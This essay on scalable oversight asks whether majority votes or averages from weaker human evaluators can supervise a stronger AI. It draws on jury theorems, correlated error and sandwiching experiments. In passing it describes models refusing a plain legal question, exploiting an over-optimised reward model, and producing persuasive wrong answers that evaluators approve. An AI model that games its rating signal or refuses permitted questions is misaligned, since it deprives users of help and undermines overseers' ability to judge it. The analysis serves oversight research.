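# Can the pooled judgments of weaker human evaluators supervise stronger AI?

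## What it means for a group of people to supervise a stronger AI

AI developers depend on human evaluators to judge what their systems produce. An evaluator reads an answer, a summary or a piece of code and records whether it is right, or which of two versions is better. These judgments are useful as long as evaluators can tell good output from bad. On a growing range of tasks they cannot, because the system draws on knowledge or skill that they lack. Researchers call the search for a solution "scalable oversight". *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the supervision of systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

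One proposed remedy is pooling, which combines several evaluators' judgments of the same output into a single judgment by majority vote, averaging or some other rule. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as an open problem whether pooled ratings improve the training of a model that has more expertise than the people rating it.

An example from American evidence law shows the difficulty. Under Rule 801, which US Courts' *The Hearsay Rule* reproduces, hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes two examples from LegalBench, a collection of legal test questions. In the first, a witness testifies that her friend Susan told her Tom was in town. This is hearsay if the point is to prove that Tom was in town. In the second,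 a party tries to prove that Arthur knew English by showing that he told Bill, in English, that he thought Mary had robbed the bank. This is not hearsay, because the party only needs to show that Arthur spoke English, not that he was right about Mary.

Suppose nine people without legal training vote on an AI's answer to the Arthur question. The answer says the remark is hearsay because Arthur made it outside court, and it quotes Rule 801 accurately. Seven of the nine accept it. The majority has approved a wrong answer, and no one could tell from the vote count that it is wrong.

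### What the verdict is for

A developer can use such a verdict in three ways. The developer can treat it as approval to send an answer to a client or add code to a product. The developer can also count it toward an evaluation score, the percentage of test answers that evaluators accepted, to compare models. Or the developer can use it as a training signal, which changes how the model answers in future. A mistaken approval lets one bad answer through, while a mistaken training signal can affect answers to questions that no evaluator saw. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) adds that the stages are connected, so a failure of oversight in one carries through to downstream systems.

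Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers commonly fit a second model to the ratings people have already given. This reward model takes an output and returns a number estimating how highly the evaluators would have rated it. The developers then adjust the AI system over many rounds so that its outputs score higher. They can also use the reward model without further training. In one comparison, Bowman and colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning on a question 20 times and kept the highest-scoring version.

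The estimate is imperfect, and optimising too hard against it exposes its faults. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, describes an experiment in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. When they optimised too hard against the reward model, the summaries became repetitive and offensive, and they had to add a penalty for straying too far from the kind of summaries people write. Some proposals apply the method repeatedly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises one, recursive reward modelling, in which successively more capable reward models help to train successively more capable systems. Both the original method and these extensions still depend on what the first evaluators were able to see.

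### Producing an answer and checking one

"Weaker" can mean that a person could not have produced the output, or that the person cannot check it. Often only one of these is true. In one of the tasks that Bowman and colleagues set, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Several participants asked the AI assistant for the passage that contained the answer, then searched the story for it. This takes seconds and confirms that the passage is in the story, whereas finding it unaided takes a full reading. Judging whether the passage answers the question still takes some thought.

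*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The models wrote judgments in excellent formal style, and at first glance both the researchers and the exam jury thought the judgments were valid. A closer reading showed that the models frequently cited statutes that do not exist or applied real provisions to points on which they had no bearing. Anyone can look up whether a statute exists, but recognizing that a real provision is irrelevant takes much of the knowledge needed to write the judgment.

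The two halves of the hearsay problem also differ in how easily a lay evaluator can check them. *UtilityBench* (2026) prints the answer OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave when a test asked what counts as hearsay. The model gave the standard definition, which a lay evaluator could check against the text of Rule 801 in a minute. But an evaluator who has misunderstood what "offered to prove the truth" means could not settle the Arthur question by reading the rule.

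Sometimes nobody needs to judge the output. Cotra points out that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, probably makes moves that the best human players could not reliably recognise as good. It could still be trained because the result of each game supplied the signal. Supervision is harder for what she calls fuzzy tasks, such as health advice, because no one can write an automatic test for them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses partial human judgments, since specialists who cannot pick the right option on a very hard question can often still name one that is definitely wrong.

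A weaker evaluator is someone who could not have produced the output and cannot, without help, reliably tell whether it is right. Someone who could not have produced the output but can reliably judge it may still be a good supervisor.

### Random error and shared error

Suppose one of the nine voters misreads the question, another is tired and a third clicks the wrong button. These errors are random, meaning that they vary independently from one evaluator to the next. Some push towards acceptance and some towards rejection, so they tend to cancel when enough people vote. A shared error pushes most evaluators the same way on the same question. If most people have learned from courtroom dramas that hearsay means repeating anything said outside court, most of them will accept the wrong answer about Arthur, and so will most of the next hundred people the developer recruits. More votes make that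 result steadier without correcting it, and can make it more likely. If each of nine evaluators independently has a 30% chance of rejecting the wrong answer, a majority rejects it only about 10% of the time. This follows from the jury theorem, the classic result on majority voting, when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

AISI lists many ways in which people could introduce what it calls systematic error into training: idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning, and moral blind spots. How much pooling helps with each depends on how it is distributed across the group. Idiosyncratic beliefs differ from person to person almost by definition, so a vote should cancel much of their effect. Errors from limited attention could be random, as with a momentary lapse, or shared, as when everyone skims the same dense paragraph and misses the same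 mistake.

Research on legal advice also offers some evidence that lay readers share a preference. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) asked UK residents to rate, from 1 to 9, how willing they would be to act on pieces of legal advice, some written by lawyers and some by a language model. Participants who did not know the source were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice, and a second experiment with 78 new people found the same. In a third, participants could tell the two kinds of text apart better than chance, so the texts do differ in ways that lay people can notice. The experiments measured willingness to act on the advice, not its correctness, and the model's advice may have been better. But if participants preferred it for its style, they would favour the model's wrong answers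 as well as its right ones, and a larger panel would share that preference.

Help from an AI may also lead evaluators to make the same errors rather than random ones. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied people who fact-check AI outputs, a task they describe as already challenging for humans. An AI assistant improved people's accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own label, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. If all the members of a panel rely on the same assistant, they will presumably repeat its mistakes.

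### The error detection rate

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a group of evaluators supervises an AI. If an AI gives 1,000 answers and 950 are correct, a group that approves all of them is right 95% of the time but catches none of the 50 errors.

The figure to watch is the error detection rate, the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the evaluators reject. Write $d$ for this rate, $f$ for the share of right outputs that they wrongly reject (false alarms), and $e$ for the share of outputs that are wrong. Then

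$$\text{accuracy} = (1-e)(1-f) + e\,d.$$

When $e$ is small, $d$ has little effect on accuracy. A second group that rejects 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones scores 89.5%. It catches most of the errors but scores lower than the group that approved everything. The gap widens as the AI improves, since approving everything scores 99% when the AI is right 99% of the time. Evaluators' accuracy could rise from one model to the next even if they got no better at judging answers.

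The error detection rate should be reported with the false-alarm rate, since a group that rejects everything detects every error. In *UtilityBench*, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash replied to the plain question about hearsay that it could not answer, and the benchmark treats the refusal as a drawback of a cautious policy. Overcautious evaluators do the same kind of harm when they reject sound work. In the example above, 95 of the second group's 135 rejections were mistakes. That proportion may be acceptable for court filings but far too high for pub-quiz answers.

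Signal detection theory uses the two rates to separate how well an overseer discriminates from how readily it rejects. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to language models that accept or reject recommendations. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the overseer tells flawed work from sound work. The criterion, $c$, measures how much evidence of a problem it requires before it rejects. An overseer can catch more errors because it discriminates better or only because it rejects more readily, and a single accuracy score does not show which. The paper presents competing hypotheses about how an overseer responds to a recommendation that comes with a long record of the steps behind it. The record might make planted errors harder to catch, or it might make the overseer quicker to reject everything, including correct work. The same distinction applies to pooling. A voting rule that needs only two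 objections out of nine to block an answer will detect more errors than a simple majority does, even though no evaluator understands the law any better.

### Sandwiching

Computing any of these rates requires knowing which outputs were wrong, so an experimenter needs ground truth, an answer established independently of the evaluators. Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching that supplies it. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group has to get good work out of the model, and the more capable group provides the standard for measuring how well they did. In one of her examples, people who cannot code must give a coding model feedback as good as expert engineers would give.

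In the sandwiching test that Bowman and colleagues worked out in detail, non-experts may use the model and any technique they can devise, but they may not get help from the experts, including written material. They stop when they are convinced that the model performs well, and then the experts evaluate it. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) defines the measure of success as the gap between what a model achieves under non-expert supervision and what it achieves under expert supervision. Bowman and colleagues relaxed the rules for their first trial. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of live experts, and they showed participants the correct answer after each question, which a supervisor of a truly superior system would never get. They also left out one of the five participants on each task because that person did better unaided than the model,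 and the test requires participants who are weaker than the model.

Two of their published conversations show what ground truth adds. In one, a participant answering a question about a restriction in a land deed asked the assistant to define each legal term, then restarted the conversation to clear its memory and asked again. The participant settled on "negative covenant", which was right. In the other, about a 1939 experiment on leadership, the participant also used fresh conversations as a cross-check. The assistant twice denied that a rival style had produced the most work, and each time favoured democratic or participative leadership instead. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer, according to the key, was "authoritarian". Both participants were careful and got replies that supported each other, so without the key an observer would have had no reason to trust one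 more than the other. An observer would have the same problem judging nine evaluators who agreed with each other.

The design works only on questions that somebody can answer, so it can't directly test the cases that cause worry, where nobody can. Bowman and colleagues hope to develop techniques reliable enough that the experts eventually become unnecessary. That will happen only if success on answerable questions carries over to those cases.

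### Why the question is a present one

On some tasks, specialists no longer outperform the AI. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* covers an April 2026 lecture in which the legal scholar Eric Posner described experiments comparing AI models with human judges. In one experiment, they had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without a mistake. In a war-crimes case, how sympathetic the defendant seemed swayed human judges at the margins, while the AI followed the law. Posner does not conclude that the models are better judges. He noted that law students are rigid in the same way, and few people would want them on the bench. But a panel of judges checking whether an AI had applied a stated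 rule correctly would now be supervising a system that makes fewer errors than they do.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* observes that AI also often outperforms unaided people at oversight, but warns that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

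Five kinds of evidence bear on whether pooling can make up for the evaluators' weakness. Mathematical proofs establish when a majority is more accurate than its individual members and what training does with the remaining errors, but not whether real evaluators meet those conditions. Experiments that give lay crowds questions experts can settle test this directly, though the crowds aren't necessarily judging an AI more capable than they are. Experiments in which people judge AI answers beyond their own knowledge come closest to the real situation, but they are slow and expensive, and the one by Bowman and colleagues had only ten participants. Replacing the human evaluators with weaker AI models makes thousands of trials affordable, on the assumption that weak models make roughly the same kinds of mistakes as people. Deployed systems that rely on mass ratings have many raters and real stakes,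 but they mostly lack an answer key, so their records show what raters agreed on far more clearly than whether the raters were right.

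## When a majority is more accurate than its members

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out how likely a majority vote is to be correct. His jury theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them right, such as whether a defendant is guilty or whether an AI's output is sound. It assumes that each of $n$ voters picks the right answer with the same probability $p$, and that one voter's success has no statistical connection with another's. If $n$ is odd, so that there are no ties, the majority is right with probability

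$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every $k$ large enough for a majority. When $p$ is above 1/2, $P_n$ rises with $n$ and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

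To see where the gain comes from, add two voters to a group of $n$. They can change the result only if the group was one vote away from the opposite verdict and both newcomers vote against the existing majority. Subtracting the chance that they spoil a correct verdict from the chance that they rescue a wrong one gives

$$P_{n+2}-P_n=\binom{n}{\frac{n+1}{2}}\,[p(1-p)]^{\frac{n+1}{2}}\,(2p-1).$$

Every factor on the right is positive except possibly the last, which is negative when $p$ is below 1/2, so each added pair of voters then makes the majority less accurate. At $p=0.4$, a majority of 11 voters is right about 25% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. A developer who knew that $p$ was 0.4 could do the opposite of whatever the group decided, but would need an independent way to learn $p$.

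The number of voters needed depends on how far $p$ is from 1/2. At $p=0.7$, 15 voters give a 95% chance of a correct majority. At $p=0.54$, the same chance requires about 420 voters.

### Relaxing the simpler assumptions

Real evaluators differ in ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a very large group of independent voters still becomes almost certain to be right if its members are better than chance on average. But adding a voter can lower the group's accuracy if the newcomer is much worse than the people already voting. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. The majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, so the expert would do better alone. Matching that expert would take about 40 independent evaluators who are each right 60% of the time. Giving better voters more weight would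 help, provided someone could identify them.

Each member's accuracy can also depend on the size of the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that members of a large, anonymous body may feel less responsible and put in less effort. This could easily happen to raters who know that 100 others are reading the same output. If moving from 11 evaluators to 101 lowered each one's accuracy from 60% to 52%, the majority would be right about 66% of the time in the larger group, compared with 75% in the smaller one.

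With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Christian List and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that a very large group voting independently will pick the right answer if each voter is more likely to choose it than any other single option. If 40% of evaluators choose the right one of four answers and the rest split evenly among the other three, the right answer gets twice as many votes as any other. If the other 60% all choose the same wrong answer, the right answer loses, so the outcome depends on whether evaluators make the same mistake as well as on how many are mistaken. When evaluators can only accept or reject an output, all mistaken votes go to the same option.

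Evaluators can also give numbers instead of votes. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected entries from a competition to guess the weight of an ox at a cattle fair, and found that the middle guess was within 0.8% of the true weight. The law of large numbers gives averages a guarantee like the one Condorcet's theorem gives majorities, but only if the guesses are right on average. If every evaluator tends to add two points to a confident answer, the average of a million evaluators will also be about two points too high. In 2021 Michael Morreau proved that the middle grade becomes reliable as the group grows if evaluators grade independently and their tendency to grade too high or too low is smaller than their chance of giving exactly the right grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this limit on bias is hardest to meet for very good or very bad work, which people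 easily under- or overrate.

### Questions that are not alike

Using a single $p$, as Condorcet does, assumes that all questions are equally hard. In practice, an evaluator who is right 62% of the time overall will find some questions easy and be badly misled by others. Question-level accuracy, $q$, is the probability that a randomly drawn evaluator judges a particular question correctly. Individual accuracy, $p$, is the average of $q$ over all questions.

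If evaluators judge each question independently, Condorcet's theorem applies to each question separately, with $q$ in place of $p$. The majority vote of a very large group is therefore right where $q$ is above 1/2, wrong where it is below, and a coin toss where it is exactly 1/2. The group's accuracy depends on the share of questions on each side of 1/2, so two sets of questions with the same average $q$ can give very different results.

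Suppose a quiz has 100 questions, and $q$, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluator answers correctly, is 0.7 for 80 of them and 0.3 for the other 20. The average evaluator scores $0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3=62\%$. The majority vote of a very large group gets the 80 right and the 20 wrong, so it scores 80%.

Suppose instead that $q$ is 0.95 on 40 questions of a 100-question exam and 0.4 on the other 60, which are mildly misleading. The average evaluator again scores 62%, since $0.4\times0.95+0.6\times0.4=0.62$. But the majority vote of a very large group gets only the 40 easy questions right and scores 40%, much worse than a single member picked at random would be expected to score.

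| Evaluators voting | Every question at 0.62 | Quiz | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 11 | 80% | 75% | 55% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% | 41% |
| Very many | 100% | 80% | 40% |

On the exam, a majority vote of eleven people is already less accurate than one person. A developer who tested evaluators one at a time and recorded only their average score would see 62% in every column and could not tell which column applied. To find out, the developer has to give the same question to many people and compare their answers with a key.

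Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, proved a theorem for this situation. Their condition, "tendency to competence", requires question-level accuracy to be 0.51 at least as often as 0.49, 0.6 at least as often as 0.4, and so on for every distance from 1/2. If this condition holds and votes are independent once the circumstances of the question are fixed, larger groups are more reliable. Their accuracy approaches the share of questions on which $q$ is above 1/2, plus half the share on which it is exactly 1/2. The quiz satisfies the condition because 0.7 is four times as common as 0.3. The exam violates it because 60 questions are at 0.4 and none are at 0.6.

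Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, conclude that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". They add that this result restores the importance of education and deliberation, which seem not to matter in Condorcet's model. If everyone is slightly better than chance on every question, a big enough crowd is always right, so there is no reason to teach anybody. If people are worse than chance on some questions, teaching can correct errors that adding voters would not. On the exam, training that raised $q$ from 0.4 to 0.55 on the 60 trap questions would add only nine points to an individual's score, but would raise a very large crowd's score from 40% to 100%.

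But the second half of their slogan depends on the condition. The condition is reasonable for a set of ordinary questions, but nothing guarantees it for the outputs of an AI more capable than its evaluators, where the mild traps could easily outnumber the moderately easy cases.

### How evaluators come to share an error

People can make the same mistake without ever speaking to one another. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the votes can still have a common cause. As Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Independent Opinions?* (2013), opinions can be statistically dependent even when people form them in isolation.

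The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several kinds of common cause, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. All of these occur in the supervision of AI. Every evaluator reads the same output, which is often the only evidence they have. The developer may train them with the same guidelines, in which case any gap in the guidelines affects everyone's judgment. And if the AI gives a persuasive explanation, it sways all of them. These causes usually make votes positively correlated. If one evaluator gets a question wrong, this suggests that the evidence or the guidelines were misleading, so the next evaluator is more likely to get it wrong too.

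An AI assistant that all the evaluators consult works like what jury theorists call an opinion leader. In a model published by Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong in 1989, each voter copies the leader's judgment with some probability, $c$, and otherwise votes independently. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by not copying and then judging correctly, which has probability $(1-c)p$. A large majority can overrule the leader's mistake only if this is more than 1/2, that is, if

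$$c<1-\frac{1}{2p}.$$

If evaluators who are right 62% of the time on their own copy the assistant more than about 19% of the time, the majority vote of a very large panel will just match the assistant's answer. For evaluators who are right 80% of the time, the limit is 37.5%. The evaluators who most need the assistant's help can therefore copy it least often if their votes are to serve as a check on it.

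Condorcet's theorem requires that votes be independent and that most people be right on the same class of questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that these two assumptions almost never hold together, because of a dilemma that Dietrich described in 2008. Most people may well be right about legal questions in general, but their votes on those questions are correlated because each question has its own misleading features. To make the votes independent, we have to fix those features, which narrows the class to something like "wrong answers about hearsay that quote Rule 801 accurately and apply it to a remark nobody offers as true". Within a class that narrow, there is no longer any reason to assume that most people are right.

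### When everyone has the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, studied the most familiar common cause. In Condorcet's model, each juror in effect receives a separate clue about the truth, whereas in theirs the truth produces one body of evidence and every juror votes on it. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Adding jurors adds no new evidence, because they all look at the same hair.

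An ideal reader doesn't know the truth but draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence. If each juror has a better than even chance of agreeing with the ideal reader, the majority becomes almost certain to agree as the jury grows. But the ideal reader is wrong whenever the evidence is misleading, so the chance of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

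Suppose that probability is $\pi$, whether or not the defendant is guilty, and each juror agrees with the ideal reader with probability $p$. Then the majority can be right in two ways. Either the evidence is sound and the majority reads it well, or the evidence is misleading and the majority misreads it:

$$P(\text{majority right})=\pi P_n+(1-\pi)(1-P_n).$$

With $\pi=0.9$ and $p=0.7$, one juror is right 66% of the time and a majority of 11 jurors about 84%. No jury, however large, is right more than 90% of the time.

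The jurors' votes are independent given the evidence, but not given the truth alone. Dietrich and List illustrate this with an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". The observer will conclude that the evidence is badly misleading and expect the eleventh juror to be wrong too. In Condorcet's model, the first ten votes would not help the observer predict the eleventh.

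The same model limits how much confidence anyone should take from a unanimous vote. Suppose an AI's answers are right 90% of the time. When an answer is right, the evidence available to evaluators supports it 95% of the time. When it is wrong, the evidence still supports it half the time, because the AI has written a plausible defence. If a vast panel approves an answer, the probability that it is right is

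$$\frac{0.9\times0.95}{0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.5}\approx 94.5\%.$$

Before the vote, the probability that the answer was correct was 90%. In Condorcet's model, a unanimous vote from a large enough panel would bring it as close to 100% as we like. Here, though, no vote can satisfy a developer's policy of releasing only answers that are at least 95% certain. Dietrich and List draw the equivalent conclusion about criminal trials, where a unanimous jury of ten million might still fail to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

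Even this model is too optimistic for weaker evaluators, because it assumes that every juror reads every body of evidence better than chance. In the hearsay example about Arthur, the evidence isn't misleading, since an ideal reader of Rule 801 would reject the AI's answer, but most of the evaluators misread it. The quality of the evidence limits how accurate a large group can be, and a group that misreads the evidence can be far less accurate than that limit.

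Condorcet's optimism is easier to defend when each evaluator can produce new evidence. Ten people who each run a different test on a piece of code learn more than ten people who only read it. But a hidden common cause can distort every test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of chemists testing a liquid for a molecule, where the liquid's acidity could throw off all their experiments. Similarly, programmers who misread the specification in the same way would all write tests that a faulty program passes.

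### How many votes a correlated group is worth

Krishna Ladha developed a more general analysis of correlated votes in the 1990s. In 1992 he showed that a majority is still more accurate than its average member if the average correlation between voters is low enough. He extended the analysis in 1993 to voters whom an observer cannot tell apart, and in 1995 he showed cases in which more independence produces better majority decisions. Dietrich and List point out that earlier models of dependence usually kept Condorcet's conclusion that a majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows, provided that votes were not too highly correlated. Correlation in those models only made accuracy rise more slowly, but when jurors share one body of evidence, accuracy approaches a limit below certainty.

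A simple formula expresses the cost of correlation. Score each evaluator's judgment 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one such score, and let $r$ be the average correlation between two evaluators. The variance of the average of $n$ scores is the sum of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, divided by $n^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x})=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r].$$

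The average of $m$ independent evaluators has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

A group of $n$ evaluators counts as $n$ independent evaluators when $r=0$ and as one when $r=1$. At $r=0.2$, nine evaluators count as about 3.5 independent evaluators, and 100 count as about 4.8. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, so at this level of correlation a group of any size is worth fewer than 5 independent votes.

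The correlation comes from differences between questions. If evaluators are independent on each question, the covariance between two of them across the whole set is just the variance of $q$, so

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{p(1-p)}.$$

This gives an $r$ of about 0.11 for the quiz and 0.31 for the exam. An unlimited number of evaluators is equivalent to about nine independent votes on the quiz and about three on the exam. Developers can estimate $r$ from test results, and researchers have done so for panels of AI judges.

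It is tempting to take the effective number and put it into Condorcet's formula. For the exam, this would mean three independent voters at 62%, who would be right 68% of the time. In fact a very large majority scores 40%. The effective number describes how much the average of the votes varies, and the same variance is compatible with very different results for the majority. The following three sets of 100 questions all have an individual accuracy of 62% and a correlation of about 0.11:

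| Question-level accuracy | Very large majority |
|---|---|
| 80 questions at 0.54, 20 at 0.94 | 100% |
| 80 questions at 0.70, 20 at 0.30 (the quiz) | 80% |
| 50 questions at 0.78, 50 at 0.46 | 50% |

In the top row, the evaluators are only just better than chance on most questions and never worse, so a large enough crowd gets everything right. In the bottom row, they are only slightly worse than chance on half the questions, but a large crowd gets all 50 of those wrong. Kaniovski (2008) reached similar conclusions with a different method. In one of his theorems, positive correlation lowers a jury's accuracy, and adding members can make the jury less accurate up to a certain size before it starts to help. In the other, he found a family of cases in which correlation makes no difference. He also showed how to calculate a jury's highest and lowest possible accuracy for a given level of individual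 accuracy and dependence.

Ladha's 1992 result shows how much can be guaranteed from the average accuracy and correlation alone. A majority is wrong only when the share of correct votes falls from its average of $p$ to 1/2 or less. A standard inequality limits the chance of such a fall to $V/(V+(p-\tfrac12)^2)$, where $V$ is the variance of that share. In a very large group $V$ is $r\,p(1-p)$. Requiring that the majority be wrong less often than a single member, whose error rate is $1-p$, gives

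$$r<\left(\frac{p-\frac12}{p}\right)^2.$$

The majority of a large group is certain to be more accurate than its members if the correlation is below a limit, which is about 0.04 for evaluators who are right 62% of the time and 0.14 for those who are right 80% of the time. Above the limit, the majority may or may not be more accurate. Pooling still helps on the quiz, where the correlation is well above the limit, but does harm on the exam, where it is further above. So a low correlation is enough to show that pooling helps evaluators who are already fairly accurate, but when the correlation is high, the individual questions have to be examined to tell whether it helps.

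### Whether diversity can make up for ability

One way to reduce shared error is to recruit people who think differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats diversity in jury models as how independent the votes are. It also mentions the rare case of negatively correlated votes, where one person tends to be right when another is wrong.

Spreading evaluators' mistakes across different questions makes their majority more accurate when most votes are correct, and less accurate when most are wrong. If three evaluators are all wrong on the same third of the questions, their majority is right 67% of the time. If each is wrong on a different third, every question gets two correct votes and the majority is always right, which beats three copies of an evaluator who is right 80% of the time. But if each is right on only a third of the questions, and a different third, every question gets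 two wrong votes and the majority is always wrong. If they were all right on the same third, the majority would be right on that third.

The best-known argument that diversity can outweigh ability concerns a different task. In *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated a search for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle. Each problem solver had three fixed step lengths. It checked the points that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to one. In a team, each solver started where the previous one had stopped, and the search ended when no one could improve on the result. Teams picked at random tended to do better than teams of the best individual performers, who got stuck in the same places because their step lengths were too similar. Hong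 and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a random team beats a team of the best.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Her main objection was that the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Hong and Page assume that wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best answer, some other type of solver can make progress. They also assume that one type is the best individual performer, and they draw teams from a pool with many copies of each type. In a large enough pool, the top performers are all copies of the same solver. A team of copies gets stuck wherever a single copy would, while a large random team contains every type and so never gets stuck. On this reading, the theorem compares a team containing every type of solver with a team of copies of the best one. It does not show that real groups of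 able people are so uniform, or that a random group contains the missing skill.

Thompson's criticism does not affect the simpler point about independent errors, which follows from the arithmetic of voting. But Hong and Page's argument has a further problem when applied to supervision. Their solvers can all see the value of any answer they look at, so when one finds a better answer, the rest recognise it and continue from there. Weaker evaluators lack this ability. A diverse panel of nine is more likely to include somebody who notices that the AI has misapplied the hearsay rule, but the panel can correct the error only if enough of the others recognise the point once they hear it. Otherwise the person who noticed is outvoted.

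### The outputs the AI gets wrong

The error detection rate depends only on how evaluators judge the AI's wrong outputs, and they may do much worse on those than on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general reason. If one of two possible verdicts is much more specific and unlikely than the other, people's accuracy easily falls below 1/2 when the unlikely one is true. Most of a climate panel may correctly judge that temperatures will rise, but few will correctly judge that they will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Errors by an AI that is nearly always right are also specific and unlikely.

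Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 outputs. Evaluators judge each output independently, with a 90% chance of accepting a right one and a 30% chance of rejecting a wrong one. A single evaluator is right $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.3=84\%$ of the time, which looks well above Condorcet's threshold. A majority vote of nine evaluators is right about 91% of the time, so pooling appears to have worked.

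All of the improvement comes from the 900 correct outputs, which the panel almost never flags as wrong. Of the 100 wrong outputs, a single evaluator catches 30 on average and the panel of nine catches about 10. A panel of 101 catches almost none, but its overall accuracy of 90% is still higher than the single evaluator's.

More generally, the error detection rate of a very large majority is the share of the AI's wrong outputs on which question-level accuracy is above 1/2:

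$$d_\infty=P\!\left(q>\tfrac12\;\middle|\;\text{the output is wrong}\right),$$

leaving aside any outputs on which $q$ is exactly 1/2. A single evaluator's detection rate is the average of $q$ over the same outputs. If 30 of the 100 wrong outputs contained slips that 80% of people notice, and the other 70 contained errors that 10% notice, a single evaluator would catch 31 of them on average and a very large majority would catch 30. If 60% of evaluators could recognise each of the 100 errors, the same majority would catch them all. Pooling can therefore make up for the weakness of individual evaluators, but only on wrong outputs that more than half of them would reject on their own.

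## What training does with errors that evaluators share

Jury theorems describe how often a majority vote is right on a fixed set of questions, such as whether each of an AI's outputs is correct. Training changes those outputs, because the developer keeps adjusting the model to earn better judgments. If most evaluators like a certain kind of wrong answer, the adjustments will make that kind of answer more common. A pooled judgment can therefore be accurate enough to score a fixed set of outputs and still be a poor target for training.

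### Keeping the best of 100

The mildest form of this pressure is selection, where the developer generates many outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each evaluator's score is the sum of the output's true quality, an error that all evaluators share, and a personal error that varies independently between evaluators. All three are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances of 1, 1 and 4. Quality then accounts for only a sixth of the variance in one evaluator's score. Averaging the scores of $n$ evaluators reduces the variance from personal error to $4/n$ but doesn't change the variance from quality or shared error, so the variance of the average is $2+4/n$.

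The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Each part contributes to a high score in proportion to its variance, so quality makes up a fraction $1/(2+4/n)$ of the winning score on average. The expected quality of the chosen output is therefore

$$2.51\,\sqrt{2+\tfrac{4}{n}}\times\frac{1}{2+\tfrac{4}{n}}=\frac{2.51}{\sqrt{2+4/n}}.$$

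Shared error has the same variance as quality, so its expected value in the chosen output is the same.

| Evaluators | Quality | Shared error | Average personal error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 4.09 | 6.14 |
| 9 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.71 | 3.92 |
| Unlimited | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 | 3.55 |

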